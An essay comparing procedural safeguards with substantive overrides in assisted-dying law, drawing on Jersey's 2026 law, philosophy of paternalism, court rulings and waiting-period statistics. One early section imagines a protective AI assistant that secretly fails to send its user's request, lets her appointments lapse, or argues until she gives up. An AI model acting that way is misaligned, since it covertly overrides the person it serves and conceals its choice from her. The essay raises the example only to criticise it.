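# Procedural safeguards for irreversible choices versus substantive override by a protective agent

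## Procedural safeguards, eligibility rules and overrides

Assisted dying is the ending of a person's life, at that person's request, with the help of a medical professional. Any law that permits it has to deal with a choice that can't be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake. Legislators have mostly responded by requiring procedural safeguards. The person has to wait, see a second doctor, show that they understand what they are asking for, and repeat the request, and someone has to document each step. If the person meets these requirements and still wants to die, the decision is theirs.

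Another way to protect people from irreversible mistakes is to stop them from acting. This has become a design question for AI assistants, which can handle a user's messages, appointments and paperwork with little instruction. A protective assistant, one that acts to keep its user from harm and against the user's wishes if necessary, might simply prevent the user's death. An assistant that maximizes empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens to them, would have a reason to do so because a dead person can no longer influence anything.

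### One request under the Jersey law

Take a 61-year-old woman who lives in Jersey, a self-governing island between England and France. She has motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control the muscles, and her doctors expect her to die within a year. Her mind is clear and she wants an assisted death.

The Assisted Dying (Jersey) Law 2026 would govern her request. The Privy Council (2026) published its full text with the order of 8 July 2026 that gave it Royal Assent. She cannot use the law yet. According to the official consolidated version, jerseylaw.je's *Assisted Dying (Jersey) Law 2026* (2026), some parts came into force on 17 July 2026, including the criminal offences and the rules for the supervising committee. The criteria, the assisted dying process and the right of appeal are not in force, and nobody may provide assisted dying until the whole law is. Innes (2026),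 in *Islanders offered chance to shape standards for assisted dying*, reported that a three-month public consultation on how the service should operate opened in September. According to Bailey (2026), in *Assisted-dying service ‘on track’ for autumn 2027 launch*, the service is expected to launch in early autumn 2027, provided that both the island's care regulator and the committee are satisfied that it is safe. Suppose that it is late 2027 and the service has opened. The law sets out the process in eight steps.

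Step 1 is the first request. She contacts the Assisted Dying Service, or someone refers her, and she meets a co-ordinating doctor who will run her case. The doctor checks that she is at least 18 and has lived in Jersey for the past 12 months. The doctor must also reasonably believe that her request is voluntary and clearly expressed. She and the doctor both sign a form.

At step 2 the same doctor assesses her against every criterion. She must have a physical condition that will probably kill her within six months, or within 12 if it is neurodegenerative, as hers is. She must also believe that she cannot bear the suffering it causes or will cause. If treatment could make that suffering bearable or extend her life past the time limit, she must believe that she could not bear the treatment either. The statute requires the doctor only to be satisfied that she really holds the belief, and a doctor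 who thinks she could bear the suffering "must ignore their own belief". The doctor must tell her about the disagreement, but the doctor's opinion has no other effect.

The rest of the first assessment concerns the decision itself. She needs decision-making capacity, which in the Jersey text means she can receive and understand the relevant information, retain it long enough, use or weigh it, and convey a decision by any means. The doctor must assume she has capacity unless there is evidence against it, and must try to arrange communication support if she needs it, which matters for someone whose speech is failing. To judge whether the decision is voluntary, the doctor has to talk to her about why she wants to die and whether anyone has pressured her. The decision must be settled, meaning she has held to it since her first request. It must also be informed, so she has to understand her condition,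 its expected course and her options for treatment and palliative care.

At step 3 a second doctor repeats the assessment, except for the age check. This doctor discloses any ties to the first doctor, and an official reviews them and can exclude a relative, friend or colleague. The second doctor may read the first doctor's form and discuss the case, so the second judgment is separate but not blind. At step 4 the patient asks again in front of a witness who knows her, is not a close relative and is unlikely to gain from her death.

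Step 5 is called "review and decision", but the co-ordinating doctor has less discretion than the title suggests. The doctor reviews the records and must approve if the first four steps were completed in accordance with the law, even if the doctor finds the death regrettable. If they were not, and repeating the faulty part does not fix the problem, the doctor must refuse.

At step 6 she plans the time and place with the practitioner who will carry out the assisted death. She can also make her final request in advance and waive the later capacity check, in case she loses capacity before then. At step 7, the death may not take place before the 14th day after she completed step 1, and two working days must have passed since the approval. The co-ordinating doctor can waive both waiting periods if two doctors expect her to die within 14 days anyway. On the day, the practitioner checks again that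 she has capacity and that nobody is pressuring her. At step 8, the practitioner has two working days after the death to send a signed account to a review panel, which examines every assisted death.

At the end of each of steps 1 to 6, she has to request the next step. If she does nothing, the process stops. She can also withdraw, or pause to ask about other care, at any time before the final act.

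### The same patient with a protective assistant

Sarah Wollaston, who chairs the supervising committee, told Bailey that patients with conditions such as motor neurone disease might need technology to communicate their wishes. Suppose one such patient speaks through an AI assistant that also manages her mail and diary, and that its designers built it to keep her alive. She dictates a message to the Service, and the assistant either doesn't send it or sends it and later lets the appointment with the second doctor lapse. A milder version of the assistant argues with her every time she raises the subject, until she gives up.

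The assistant could understand her, have a months-long, consistent record of her reasons that is better than either doctor's, and still block the request. In this it differs from the statute, and a simple test of the difference is to ask what she could show that would change the answer.

With a procedural safeguard, she could show something about her choice. Such a safeguard is a step that tests, delays or records how a person makes a choice and leaves the final decision to that person. Evidence that she understands, or that nobody has leaned on her, gets her through. An eligibility criterion is a general rule, fixed in advance, about who may make the choice at all, and here the relevant evidence is a birth certificate, a proof of address or a prognosis. A substantive override is the prevention of a person's choice because another agent judges the outcome bad. Nothing about the quality of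 her decision counts against that, because her decision was never the objection. (Philosophers draw a similar line between soft paternalism, which interferes only to find out whether a choice is voluntary or to stop one that is not, and hard paternalism, which interferes with voluntary choices for the person's own good.)

Sorted by what each part does, the Jersey law looks like this:

| Step | Procedural safeguards | Eligibility criteria |
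|---|---|---|
| 1. First request | Signed form; check that the request is voluntary and clear | Age 18 or over; 12 months' residence |
| 2. First assessment | Tests of capacity and of whether the decision is voluntary, clear, settled and informed | Terminal physical condition within the time limit; suffering the patient believes unbearable; age; residence |
| 3. Independent assessment | The same tests by a second doctor; screening for ties between the doctors | The same health rules; residence |
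| 4. Second request | Repetition before a witness; renewed tests of the choice | Residence |
| 5. Review and decision | Check that steps 1 to 4 followed the law | None of its own |
| 6. Care planning | Information about options; renewed check of capacity and pressure | Residence |
| 7. Final review | Minimum waiting time; last check of capacity and pressure | Residence |
| 8. Review after death | Report to the panel; examination of every case | None |

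The drafters listed capacity and voluntariness as "criteria" alongside age and residence. This report classes capacity as a safeguard, because a finding that the patient lacks it concerns how she is choosing. The suffering rule fits neither category neatly, since it limits who may ask but lets the patient judge how much she is suffering.

However the borderline items are classified, the right-hand column still has entries, so assisted-dying laws of this kind are not purely procedural. A second patient, who has cancer and a prognosis of nine months, is ineligible under the Jersey law even if her reasons are as clear and steady as the first patient's. She could fairly complain that, for her, an eligibility criterion works just like an override, because the legislature has judged that people outside a certain group should not have this help, and she cannot change that by proving her competence.

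The complaint is partly right, since a terminal-illness rule does contain a judgment about outcomes. The rule differs from the assistant's behaviour because an elected assembly made that judgment in public and for everyone, and she can read the rule beforehand and campaign to change it. It also doesn't allow her doctor to add a private judgment. The first patient, whose assistant quietly failed to send a message, may not even know that anyone made a decision.

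Declining to help is a separate case. Health professionals outside the assisted dying Service may refuse to take part on any grounds, and may refuse even to give information. A professional who withholds information must tell the patient that they are using this right, that the Service might be able to help her, and how to find its contact details. The patient loses that professional's help, but the choice is still hers. An assistant could in principle decline in the same way without overriding anyone's choice.

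### Two ways of being wrong

Any system for handling such requests can mistakenly approve a choice that was confused, coerced or passing, or mistakenly refuse one that was informed, free and settled. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. A stricter capacity test, for example, will catch more confused people but also turn away some who were only exhausted or hard to understand. The cancer patient's refusal also counts as mistaken by this definition, even though her doctor applied the law correctly, and the legislature accepted such refusals when it fixed the time limit.

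People usually think mistaken approval is worse than mistaken refusal, mainly because it is irreversible. A person wrongly refused an assisted death can ask again, see another doctor or go to court. After a wrongly approved death, the person cannot complain, so the error is also harder to discover. The penalties in the Privy Council text are likewise heavier for coercing a person into an assisted death, which carries up to 14 years in prison, than for coercing a person out of one, which carries a fine.

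A little arithmetic makes the reasoning explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a request is mistaken, *A* the harm of carrying out a mistaken request, and *R* the harm of preventing a sound one. Approval then has an expected harm of *pA* and refusal one of (1 − *p*)*R*, so refusal does less harm whenever

*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the two harms are equal, refusal is better only when the request is more likely mistaken than not. If *A* is nine times *R*, refusal is better once the chance of a mistake exceeds one in ten. Nobody has measured *A* or *R*, and no doctor works this way. Still, under the formula, the case for caution depends on *R* staying small relative to *A*.

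A refusal does little harm when it only delays the choice, but a terminally ill patient may die, or lose the capacity to ask, before she gets another hearing. The Jersey law allows 28 days to appeal against a refusal and treats the appeal as withdrawn if the patient dies. The refusal is then as final as an approval would have been. She may have lived through the weeks she was trying to avoid, and no court can compensate her for them.

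Several provisions reduce the risk that the safeguards will block an eligible patient. Doctors can lift the waiting time when death is close, a patient can make her final request before she loses capacity, and a patient who fails an assessment of her health, capacity or the quality of her decision can ask for a further opinion. Other provisions guard against wrongful approval. A person with a special interest in the patient's care, such as a relative, may appeal against an approval, and the process halts while the appeal is pending. The deadline for appealing is 28 days, but the death can lawfully take place two working days after the approval, so an appeal made within the deadline may still come too late. Lengthening the interval between approval and death would give objectors more time, but it would harm a patient who has only ten days to live.

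The protective assistant avoids this dilemma by disregarding mistaken refusals. If it prevents every assisted death, it never takes part in a mistaken approval, but it wrongly refuses every sound request. A developer who counted only mistaken approvals would find no errors.

### Why a suicidal crisis is a different situation

A suicidal crisis calls for a different response from an assessed request. The person is in acute distress, which often eases within hours or days, and nobody has established whether they can weigh what they are doing, whether someone is pressuring them or whether treatment would help. So *p* is high, and because the person usually has no illness that will soon kill them, *R* is mostly the harm caused by delay. Intervening immediately keeps every later choice open. The person needs company, a crisis line or emergency care now, not a two-week procedure. Jersey's law also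 separates the two situations. An assisted death does not count as suicide, solely mental conditions such as depression do not qualify, and anyone who intentionally encourages or assists a suicide outside the procedure faces up to 14 years in prison. If the woman with motor neurone disease fell into a suicidal crisis halfway through her assessments, she would need the same urgent help as anyone else.

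### Where assisted dying is lawful in late 2026

Jersey's assembly passed its assisted dying law by 32 votes to 16 in February 2026 (Curphey, 2026, *Assisted dying has been legalised in the first jurisdiction*). It was the first such law in the British Isles to receive Royal Assent. The Isle of Man had passed a bill in March 2025, but the UK Ministry of Justice doubted that its safeguards satisfied the European Convention on Human Rights. The island's parliament strengthened the safeguards in June 2026, and the bill received Royal Assent on 16 October (Curphey, 2026, *Isle of Man’s Assisted Dying Bill granted Royal Assent*). A bill for England and Wales failed.

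Some form of assisted dying is lawful in the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Spain, Austria, Switzerland, Canada, Colombia, New Zealand, all six Australian states and a minority of US states, beginning with Oregon. Eligibility rules vary. Oregon requires a terminal illness with a prognosis of six months or less, whereas the Netherlands requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement and sets no limit on life expectancy.

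## How philosophers and courts separate testing a choice from judging it

The distinction between soft and hard paternalism comes from a debate much older than assisted-dying laws. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. But if a bystander knows a bridge is unsafe and has no time to warn someone about to cross it, Mill wrote, the bystander may seize the walker and turn him back. This does not really infringe the walker's liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river".

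If crossing is a risk rather than a certain disaster, the bystander's permission to intervene ends once the walker has heard the warning, and only the walker can decide whether the risk is worth taking. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect. He did not say what the bystander should do about someone who knows the outcome for certain and chooses it.

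Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, took up that case in "Paternalism" (1972). He asked which restrictions rational people would agree to in advance, much as they might buy insurance, and thought they would want some protection against decisions that are "far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible". He saw no reason for them to accept an absolute ban on suicide, but thought they might well accept an enforced waiting period, since everyone knows that great fear or depression can pass. He also imagined a board of a psychologist and a member picked by the applicant, which would have to meet the applicant and discuss the decision. The applicant would not need the board's approval. Dworkin admitted that this was hard to picture in practice, and that if no such arrangement could work, perhaps there should be no restriction at all.

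Doctors under a law like Jersey's have more power than Dworkin's board, because they can refuse. Joel Feinberg, another American philosopher, offered a justification for such a power in "Legal Paternalism" (1971). In his view, the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially non-voluntary, or when it has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. In his example, a patient asks a doctor for a drug purely for pleasure, and the doctor tells him it will injure him. If the patient disputes the medical facts, the state can side with the doctor, because the patient is mistaken about what he is choosing. If he accepts the facts and still thinks the pleasure is worth the injury, the state may check that he means it but then has no further ground for stopping him. If he says he wants the injury itself, his request is odd enough to justify a closer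 look.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg added a sliding standard. The graver and less reversible the harm, the more fully voluntary the choice must be before others allow it.

### The argument and where it can fail

The case for procedure can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent adult's voluntary choice about their own life is theirs to make, even if it harms them.
2. A confused, ignorant or coerced choice is not voluntary, so stopping it does not override the person's will.
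3. Nobody can tell at a glance which kind of choice a dangerous one is, and a short delay costs far less than an irreversible mistake.
4. Therefore others may hold up a dangerous choice while they test it. They may go on preventing it if it fails the test, and must let it proceed if it passes.

Hard paternalists hold that some voluntary choices are not the chooser's to make. They can cite Mill, who opposed enforcing a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that freedom does not include the freedom to give up one's freedom. Death also ends all later choices, so hard paternalists see no reason to treat it differently. In "A Right of Self-Termination?" (1999), J. David Velleman gave a version of this argument based on dignity. In his view, a person's interests matter only because the person matters, so it makes no sense to destroy the person for the sake of those interests.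 He left room for cases in which suffering is already destroying someone's dignity.

One answer to this is that a slave lives on under someone else's control and may later want to be free, whereas a dead person has no later wishes for the choice to frustrate. Another draws on Feinberg, who compared a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty, which other countries may not set aside just because they could govern the nation better. Neither answer will persuade someone who believes that a life has a value its owner cannot waive. That person would think the choice should be refused even after a flawless assessment, so evidence about capacity or pressure would not settle the disagreement.

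Another problem with the claim about involuntary choices is that voluntariness comes in degrees. Feinberg's sliding standard works much like the formula *p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*) for when refusal does less harm. As *A*, the harm of a mistaken approval, grows, the assessor should tolerate less doubt. If the assessor treats death as infinitely bad, the threshold falls to zero and any doubt justifies refusal. Since nobody can remove all doubt about another person's mind, an assessor could start from soft paternalism and end up refusing everyone.

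Feinberg suggested that the state might presume that every slavery contract is involuntary, because testing whether people sign them voluntarily would be expensive and unreliable. A legislature could make the same argument about requests to die.

A dying patient may lose the choice altogether during a short delay. Dworkin and Feinberg also had little data on how often waiting changes people's minds.

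### What German legislators may and may not require

In 2015 the German parliament made it a crime to provide assisted suicide as a professionalised service, punishable by up to three years in prison. Seriously ill people, assisted-suicide associations, doctors and lawyers challenged the ban before the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht), which declared it void on 26 February 2020. The official English text, *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020), sets out when a decision to die counts as free. An acute psychological disorder must not be shaping the person's will. The person must know the relevant facts, including the alternatives, and nobody may subject them to undue influence or pressure. The decision must also be lasting to some degree and show "a certain internal stability".

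The judges had heard expert evidence that free decisions of this kind are not the norm. Between 80% and 90% of people who survive an unpremeditated attempt later consider it a mistake. About 90% of people who die by suicide have a psychological condition, most often depression. These figures describe people in crisis far more than people whose requests doctors have spent weeks assessing, so they support screening much more strongly than they support refusing everyone who has been screened. The evidence also shows that a diagnosis does not by itself mean incapacity, since depression was present in 40% to 60% of the deaths but limited the person's capacity to consent in only about 20% to 25%.

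A legislature may therefore impose duties to inform and waiting periods. Compulsory counselling is also consistent with the court's holding that a free decision needs comprehensive advice about the alternatives. The legislature can require providers to obtain official approval, ban especially dangerous forms of assistance, and punish breaches. It may also require different proof, depending on the circumstances, that a decision is serious and lasting.

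Parliament may not make assistance conditional on a diagnosis of incurable or terminal illness. The court reasoned that limiting the right to certain illnesses or motives means judging the person's reasons, which the state may not do. Parliament also may not ban assistance merely to keep the number of cases low or to express the majority's disapproval. The 2015 ban failed because it placed every such decision under "an irrefutable blanket suspicion of lacking freedom and reflection", which is nearly the presumption that Feinberg had entertained.

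The cancer patient with a nine-month prognosis, whom Jersey's law excludes, would have had a strong case in the German court. Under its approach, her illness can affect how assessors test her decision, but it can't determine whether she may ask for help to die. Most assisted-dying laws combine procedural safeguards with an eligibility criterion based on illness, which the German judges in effect classed as a substantive override.

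The court also answered the hard paternalist's argument from dignity. It accepted that a person who freely chooses death gives up the basis of all later self-determination, but reasoned that dignity cannot be a reason for denying self-determination because it is the reason for respecting it. Velleman would presumably say that this misses his point, since he was writing about the value of the person, not the value of choosing.

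The right also has to be usable. Parliament had exempted from punishment relatives who helped without pay and doctors who helped in isolated cases. But few doctors were willing and many professional codes forbade them to help, so the court found that most people had no real option. Nobody can be obliged to assist, however. Parliament has struggled to create the framework that the judgment permits. It rejected two bills on 6 July 2023, according to Australian Care Alliance, a campaign group.

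### The duty to find out

German lawmakers may test whether a decision is free, but the European Court of Human Rights had already held in *Case of Haas v. Switzerland* (2011) that states must. A man who had lived with serious psychiatric illness for many years wanted to obtain the means to end his life without the prescription that Swiss law requires, which he could get only after a thorough psychiatric assessment.

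The court held that the right to respect for private life includes a right to decide how and when one's life will end, for people who can reach that decision freely. It also held that the right to life obliges the authorities to stop someone from ending their life if the decision is not free or not fully informed. States must therefore have a procedure "capable of ensuring" that the decision corresponds to the person's free will, and a full psychiatric assessment is one way to meet that duty. The judges unanimously found that Switzerland had not violated the man's rights.

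He made the serious counter-argument that a right is useless if it depends on an examination nobody will carry out. He had written to 170 psychiatrists and none would assess him. Some lacked the time or the expertise, some objected on ethical grounds and others thought his illness treatable. The court agreed that psychiatrists had reason to fear prosecution, but it was not convinced that finding one had been impossible. He had sent the letters only after losing in the Swiss courts, and in them he had ruled out any therapy in advance, which was unlikely to encourage a doctor to take him on. The Swiss government also cited a study in which two associations had assisted 12 people with psychiatric illnesses between 2001 and 2004. The court therefore found that his right was not "merely theoretical or illusory".

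The Strasbourg judges required the applicant to show that the route was unavailable, and gave Switzerland wide discretion. Nine years later, the German court looked at what patients could obtain in practice. Under that stricter approach, the 170 refusals would have deserved more attention than the Strasbourg judges gave them.

### Four tests of a genuine procedure

Legislators, doctors and software designers can call something a safeguard whether or not it is one. The argument for procedure and the two judgments suggest four ways to check.

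A genuine procedural safeguard has a time limit. Delaying a voluntary choice is justified because nobody yet knows whether it is voluntary, and that justification ends once someone has had a fair chance to find out.

A test of a choice has to base its finding on something other than the choice itself, such as delusions, missing information or a relative's threats. An unusual choice may be a reason to look more closely, as with Feinberg's patient who wanted to be injured, but it is not proof of incapacity.

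Voluntariness is a matter of degree, so an examiner can easily describe disapproval of a choice as doubt about capacity, or can overlook real doubt because they approve of the choice. An independent reviewer can check the assessment for both errors. In *Mortier v. Belgium* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that a Belgian review body was not independent enough.

Finally, a genuine test can end with the choice going ahead, in practice as well as on paper. If none of the person's answers could lead to that, the examiner is not testing the choice.

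A hard paternalist will not accept that last requirement. But the tests distinguish procedural safeguards from substantive overrides, and someone who thinks overrides are sometimes right can still use the tests to say which of the two they are defending.

### Austria's 12-week wait

Austria's assisted-suicide law, in force since 2022, makes most people wait at least 12 weeks between their first medical consultation and signing a formal declaration. For a patient in the terminal phase of an illness, the wait is two weeks. Two doctors have to see each person.

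Twelve weeks is a long time for a sick person, but the wait counts as a procedure because the law fixes its length in advance, it expires by itself, and it implies nothing about the patient's capacity. The second doctor also provides an independent check. The weakness is that 12 weeks is only a minimum. The period starts once the patient has found a doctor willing to hold the first consultation, and setting a minimum does not shorten that search.

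The wait also amounts to a refusal for some patients, although nobody has judged their decision. A patient with a fast-moving brain disease, for example, might not yet be in the terminal phase but lose decision-making capacity in eight weeks, before the wait ends. She could not get approval, even if she were as clear and settled as anyone. An exception for approaching loss of capacity would solve this, but it would shorten the test for people whose minds are already under threat from disease.

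### A capacity test that nobody can pass

Suppose an assessor believes that wanting to die is always a symptom. Every applicant then fails the capacity test by applying. The procedure may still look flawless, with interviews, a standard form and a signed conclusion.

A little probability shows why this isn't a test. Let *m* be the chance that a mistaken request fails it and *s* the chance that a sound one does. If *p* was the chance of a mistake beforehand, then after a failure it is

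*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

A good test has a high *m* and a low *s*, so a failure raises the probability of a mistake. If everyone fails, *m* and *s* both equal 1 and the expression reduces to *p*, so the assessor learns nothing from the result.

A second opinion does not help if the second assessor shares the belief. The Swiss government took a more careful position when it defended strict controls in *Case of Haas v. Switzerland*. It submitted that psychiatry regards the wish to die as a symptom, but it distinguished a wish that expresses illness from an autonomous, considered and sustained decision, and argued that a specialist needs time to tell them apart. If specialists could never find that a decision was autonomous, requiring their assessment would amount to a ban.

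### Noelia Castillo

In Spain, the challenge came from outside the procedure. Noelia Castillo, a young woman from Catalonia, had been paraplegic since a suicide attempt in October 2022. Spanish law allows euthanasia for a serious and incurable illness, or for a serious, chronic and disabling condition that causes constant and intolerable suffering. It does not require a terminal prognosis.

The anonymised judgment by the Barcelona judge Urbón Reig (2025), which matches the facts of her case, describes how carefully her doctors tried to separate her request from the earlier crisis. She had said in 2023 that she wanted euthanasia, and she agreed with the staff of her rehabilitation clinic to wait until a year after the injury. A hospital ethics committee met three times before she applied formally in April 2024. Two doctors supported the request, and a psychiatrist examined her again in June.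 In July all 19 members of the Catalan commission that reviews such requests voted to approve hers.

Her death was scheduled for 2 August 2024. Her father went to court the day before, supported by the campaign group Abogados Cristianos (Christian Lawyers).

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Barcelona administrative court | Suspends the procedure; confirms this on 9 August |
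| 14 March 2025 | Same court | Father has no standing to sue, and his case also fails on the merits |
| 19 September 2025 | High Court of Justice of Catalonia | Father does have standing, but the approval was lawful |
| 21 January 2026 | Supreme Court | Declines to hear his appeal |
| 20 February 2026 | Constitutional Court | Announces that it has rejected his appeal |
| March 2026 | European Court of Human Rights | Refuses to suspend the procedure, without ruling on the merits |
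| 26 March 2026 | Barcelona judge | Refuses a last-minute injunction; Castillo, aged 25, dies the same day |

The Supreme Court's order, Tribunal Supremo (2026), confirms the stages up to January. Pinedo's *Spain’s top court rejects father’s bid to halt daughter’s euthanasia* (2026) reports the Constitutional Court's decision, and Ara's *The Constitutional Court closes the door on the last attempt* (2026) adds that it was unanimous. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Euthanasia, rejected stop for paralysed 25-year-old Spanish woman* and The Washington Times (2026) report the last two refusals.

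Castillo's father argued in part that her request was another symptom of her mental illness and would change with treatment. The judge asked for evidence. The father had said that numerous witnesses saw her change her mind daily, but he called none of them and submitted no medical report on her capacity. Psychiatrists and court-appointed forensic doctors all found that she could decide. The only document the father submitted was a handwritten note from late July 2024 in which she asked for a six-month postponement. Castillo testified that two acquaintances from a religious community had woken her after a sleepless night and dictated it. The hospital had taken the note seriously as a possible change of mind and checked it within days. Its medical director went to see her and then called a notary, who recorded on 30 July that she wanted to proceed.

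Under Spanish law, a doctor and a lawyer from the commission examine each request, and the full commission decides only if they disagree. In this case the two agreed that she qualified, but recorded a disagreement as an extra safeguard, so that all 19 members would consider a difficult case. The Tribunal Supremo repeated the High Court's description of this as a surprising and reprehensible irregularity, but found that it had not changed the result or deprived either side of a defence. Even so, people who must follow a procedure need to be able to trust that the officials running it are following it too.

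The Spanish courts met most of the four tests. They did not treat Castillo's wish as proof of incapacity, they were independent of the commission, and they could and did say yes. But they had no effective time limit, and she died 601 days after the date originally set. A dispute over which court should hear the case took eleven weeks of that time. The trial took place in March 2025, and appeals took another year without changing its findings on her capacity. Every court refused to let her father override her choice, but the delay in effect allowed him to do so throughout that time.

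The High Court gave a reasonable answer: recognising a parent's standing does not mean the parent will win, and the greater danger lies in decisions that nobody can review or reverse. If the death goes ahead while a court deliberates, the court's review comes too late to prevent it. This is a good argument for suspending an approval, but not for a 20-month suspension, because courts can hear urgent cases quickly when they have to.

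After her death, her mother raised a different objection, complaining to the United Nations that the state had failed to protect her daughter as a victim of gender-based violence (Vázquez, 2026, *La madre de Noelia Castillo presenta una queja a la ONU*). She did not dispute how the authorities had applied the euthanasia law. Testing a choice cannot resolve this complaint, because a person may choose freely and clearly among options that other people's failures have narrowed. The Bundesverfassungsgericht recognised the same difficulty and held that the state must counter circumstances that push people towards death, but may not make up for poor care by taking the decision away from them.

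The administrative judges of Spain's Supreme Court have since voted 23 to 9 to let relatives challenge a euthanasia approval, according to Ara's *The Supreme Court allows people with a "close connection" to request* (2026). Sur in English's *Spanish Supreme Court rules parents can legally appeal against a child’s euthanasia* (2026) says relatives must show a close and active bond with the person and reasonable evidence that someone breached a safeguard, for instance because consent was flawed or the person lacked capacity. Dissenting judges called this an intolerable intrusion into personal autonomy. A strict evidence requirement might have ended the Castillo litigation early, since her father had almost no evidence. But the majority also faulted a lower court for dismissing a father's claim before an initial stage of evidence, which could make such cases longer. Barna News' *Barcelona Court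 Ends Case Blocking Man's Euthanasia* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a father had blocked his 56-year-old son's access to euthanasia in the courts for two years before withdrawing the case.

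## Waiting periods

Since Dworkin and Feinberg wrote, evidence has accumulated about what happens to people during waiting periods. Oregon has had one for assisted dying since 1997. California and Canada cut theirs back within about six years of introducing them because so many patients were dying or losing capacity before the wait ended. Research on suicide and on the moods of terminally ill people gives more support to waiting periods.

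### What a delay can do

A wish to die may follow a bad night or a frightening scan and fade within days, and a waiting period gives it time to fade. The patient may also learn something new during the wait, such as a revised prognosis or that a hospice can relieve their breathlessness, but only if somebody uses the time to provide that information. If the patient asks again at the end of the wait, the repeated request is evidence that the decision is settled, which a doctor can't get from a single conversation.

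The delay burdens every patient but benefits only those who would have changed their minds or learned something important. Patients may spend the extra days in pain or distress. Some die or lose decision-making capacity before the wait ends, as can happen under Austria's 12-week rule.

### Oregon and California

Oregon's law requires at least 15 days between a patient's first spoken request and the prescription. Since 2020, patients whose doctors expect them to die sooner than that have not had to wait. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 193 (30%) of the 637 people who received prescriptions in 2025 had this exemption. If their doctors' estimates were right, most of these people would have died before they could get a prescription under the original rule.

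The figure doesn't show how many people the waiting period still prevents from getting a prescription, because the state starts counting when a doctor writes one. Someone who asked, had no exemption and died on the ninth day does not appear in it. The exemption depends on how soon the patient will die, so a patient with a brain tumour who will probably live for two months but be confused within ten days still has to wait.

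Many patients take longer than the law requires. Among those who died under the law in 2025, the median time from first request to death was 24 days, down from 39 days for 1998 to 2023. The exemption probably explains part of the fall. At least one patient in 2025 died on the same day as their first request.

Oregon's patients also decide whether and when to use the prescription, so after the official wait they have a second one that they can end or extend as they like. Of the 637 people, 358 had used the prescription by the time of the count and 100 had died of other causes without using it. The state did not know what the remaining 179 had done. Some of the 100 may have changed their minds, while others may have wanted only the reassurance of having the option or become too ill to use it.

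California's law took effect in 2016, also with a 15-day wait between two spoken requests. Legislators cut this to 48 hours in 2021. Ryan Spielvogel, a Californian doctor, explained the change to the British MPs examining the bill for England and Wales (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2025). He said about 30% of patients had died during the wait, which he gave as 14 days. He added that patients had usually been thinking about assisted dying for weeks before they first asked, and that their decisions hardly ever changed between the two requests.

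The 30% figure overstates the effect of the rule itself. Finding two willing doctors and arranging appointments takes time even where the law sets no minimum, and some of these patients would have died during that time anyway. Spielvogel's remark about changes of mind may leave some out, because a patient who has second thoughts may not make the next appointment, and the doctor may never learn why. He was also giving MPs an impression rather than a count. Still, the people he described had made a formal request to a doctor prepared to help them, and it would be surprising if many of them had asked on a whim.

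Jessica Kaan, who practises in Oregon and Washington, told the same committee that Washington had reduced its wait from 15 days to seven in 2023, mainly to improve access in places with few doctors. She liked Oregon's exemption because some patients decide very late, and 15 days is "an incredibly long time" for a dying person who is suffering.

### Canada's ten days and ninety days

Canada's 2016 law required ten clear days between the patient's signed request and the assisted death. Doctors and nurse practitioners could shorten the period if the patient was about to die or lose capacity. In 2020, they shortened it for 34.3% of the people who received an assisted death, according to government figures cited in *Experiences of healthcare providers with eligible patients' loss of decision-making capacity* (Variath, Peter and colleagues, 2022).

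In March 2021, Canada's Parliament removed the ten-day wait for medical assistance in dying for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. It also extended eligibility to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable, who must wait at least 90 days. Practitioners may shorten the 90 days only if they have finished both assessments and agree that the person will soon lose the capacity to consent.

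| Place | Original minimum wait | Minimum wait now |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days | 15 days, or none if the patient is likely to die sooner (since 2020) |
| Washington | 15 days | 7 days (since 2023) |
| California | 15 days | 48 hours (since 2022) |
| Canada, death foreseeable | 10 days | None (since 2021) |
| Canada, death not foreseeable | Not eligible | 90 days (since 2021) |

The two Canadian periods also differ in when they start and what must happen during them. The ten days began when the patient signed the request, by which time they might already have spent weeks finding someone to take it seriously. Close, Downie and White (2023), in *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law*, interviewed 32 practitioners, one of whom recalled patients' anger at learning, after a slow process, that the waiting period was only starting. The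 90 days begin with the first assessment and run while the assessments continue. During that time, the practitioners must tell the person about counselling, disability support and palliative care, offer consultations with the relevant professionals, and consult someone with expertise in the condition if neither of them has it. Both practitioners must also agree that the person has seriously considered the alternatives.

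These duties achieve little if the services are unavailable. Pesut, Thorne and colleagues (2021) interviewed 50 nurses and nurse practitioners for *Navigating medical assistance in dying from Bill C-14 to Bill C-7* and heard that a person in severe pain might wait six months for a pain clinic appointment. That person could complete the 90 days without seeing the specialist whose advice was the reason for the delay.

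Nearly all the practitioners whom Close and colleagues interviewed welcomed the removal of the ten-day waiting period. They described it as arbitrary and said it often just prolonged suffering. One disagreed, because the ten days had given patients a chance to pause and families time to come together, and had put less pressure on practitioners. The interviewees were mostly very experienced, with a median of about 112 cases each, so they are well placed to describe the harm the delay caused. But people who do this work probably think well of most requests, which makes their views weaker evidence on whether the delay was ever needed.

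Canada's federal statistics do include people who changed their minds. The latest figures, for 2024, come from Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025). That year 16,499 people received an assisted death, 4,017 died before they could receive one, and assessors found 1,327 requests ineligible, as CKPG Today (2025) reported. Another 689 people withdrew their requests, about 3% of the total, while those who died before the procedure made up about 18%. Since most of these patients no longer faced a compulsory wait, the 18% indicates roughly how many people die during such a process anyway, and how much of California's 30% might have had causes other than the waiting period.

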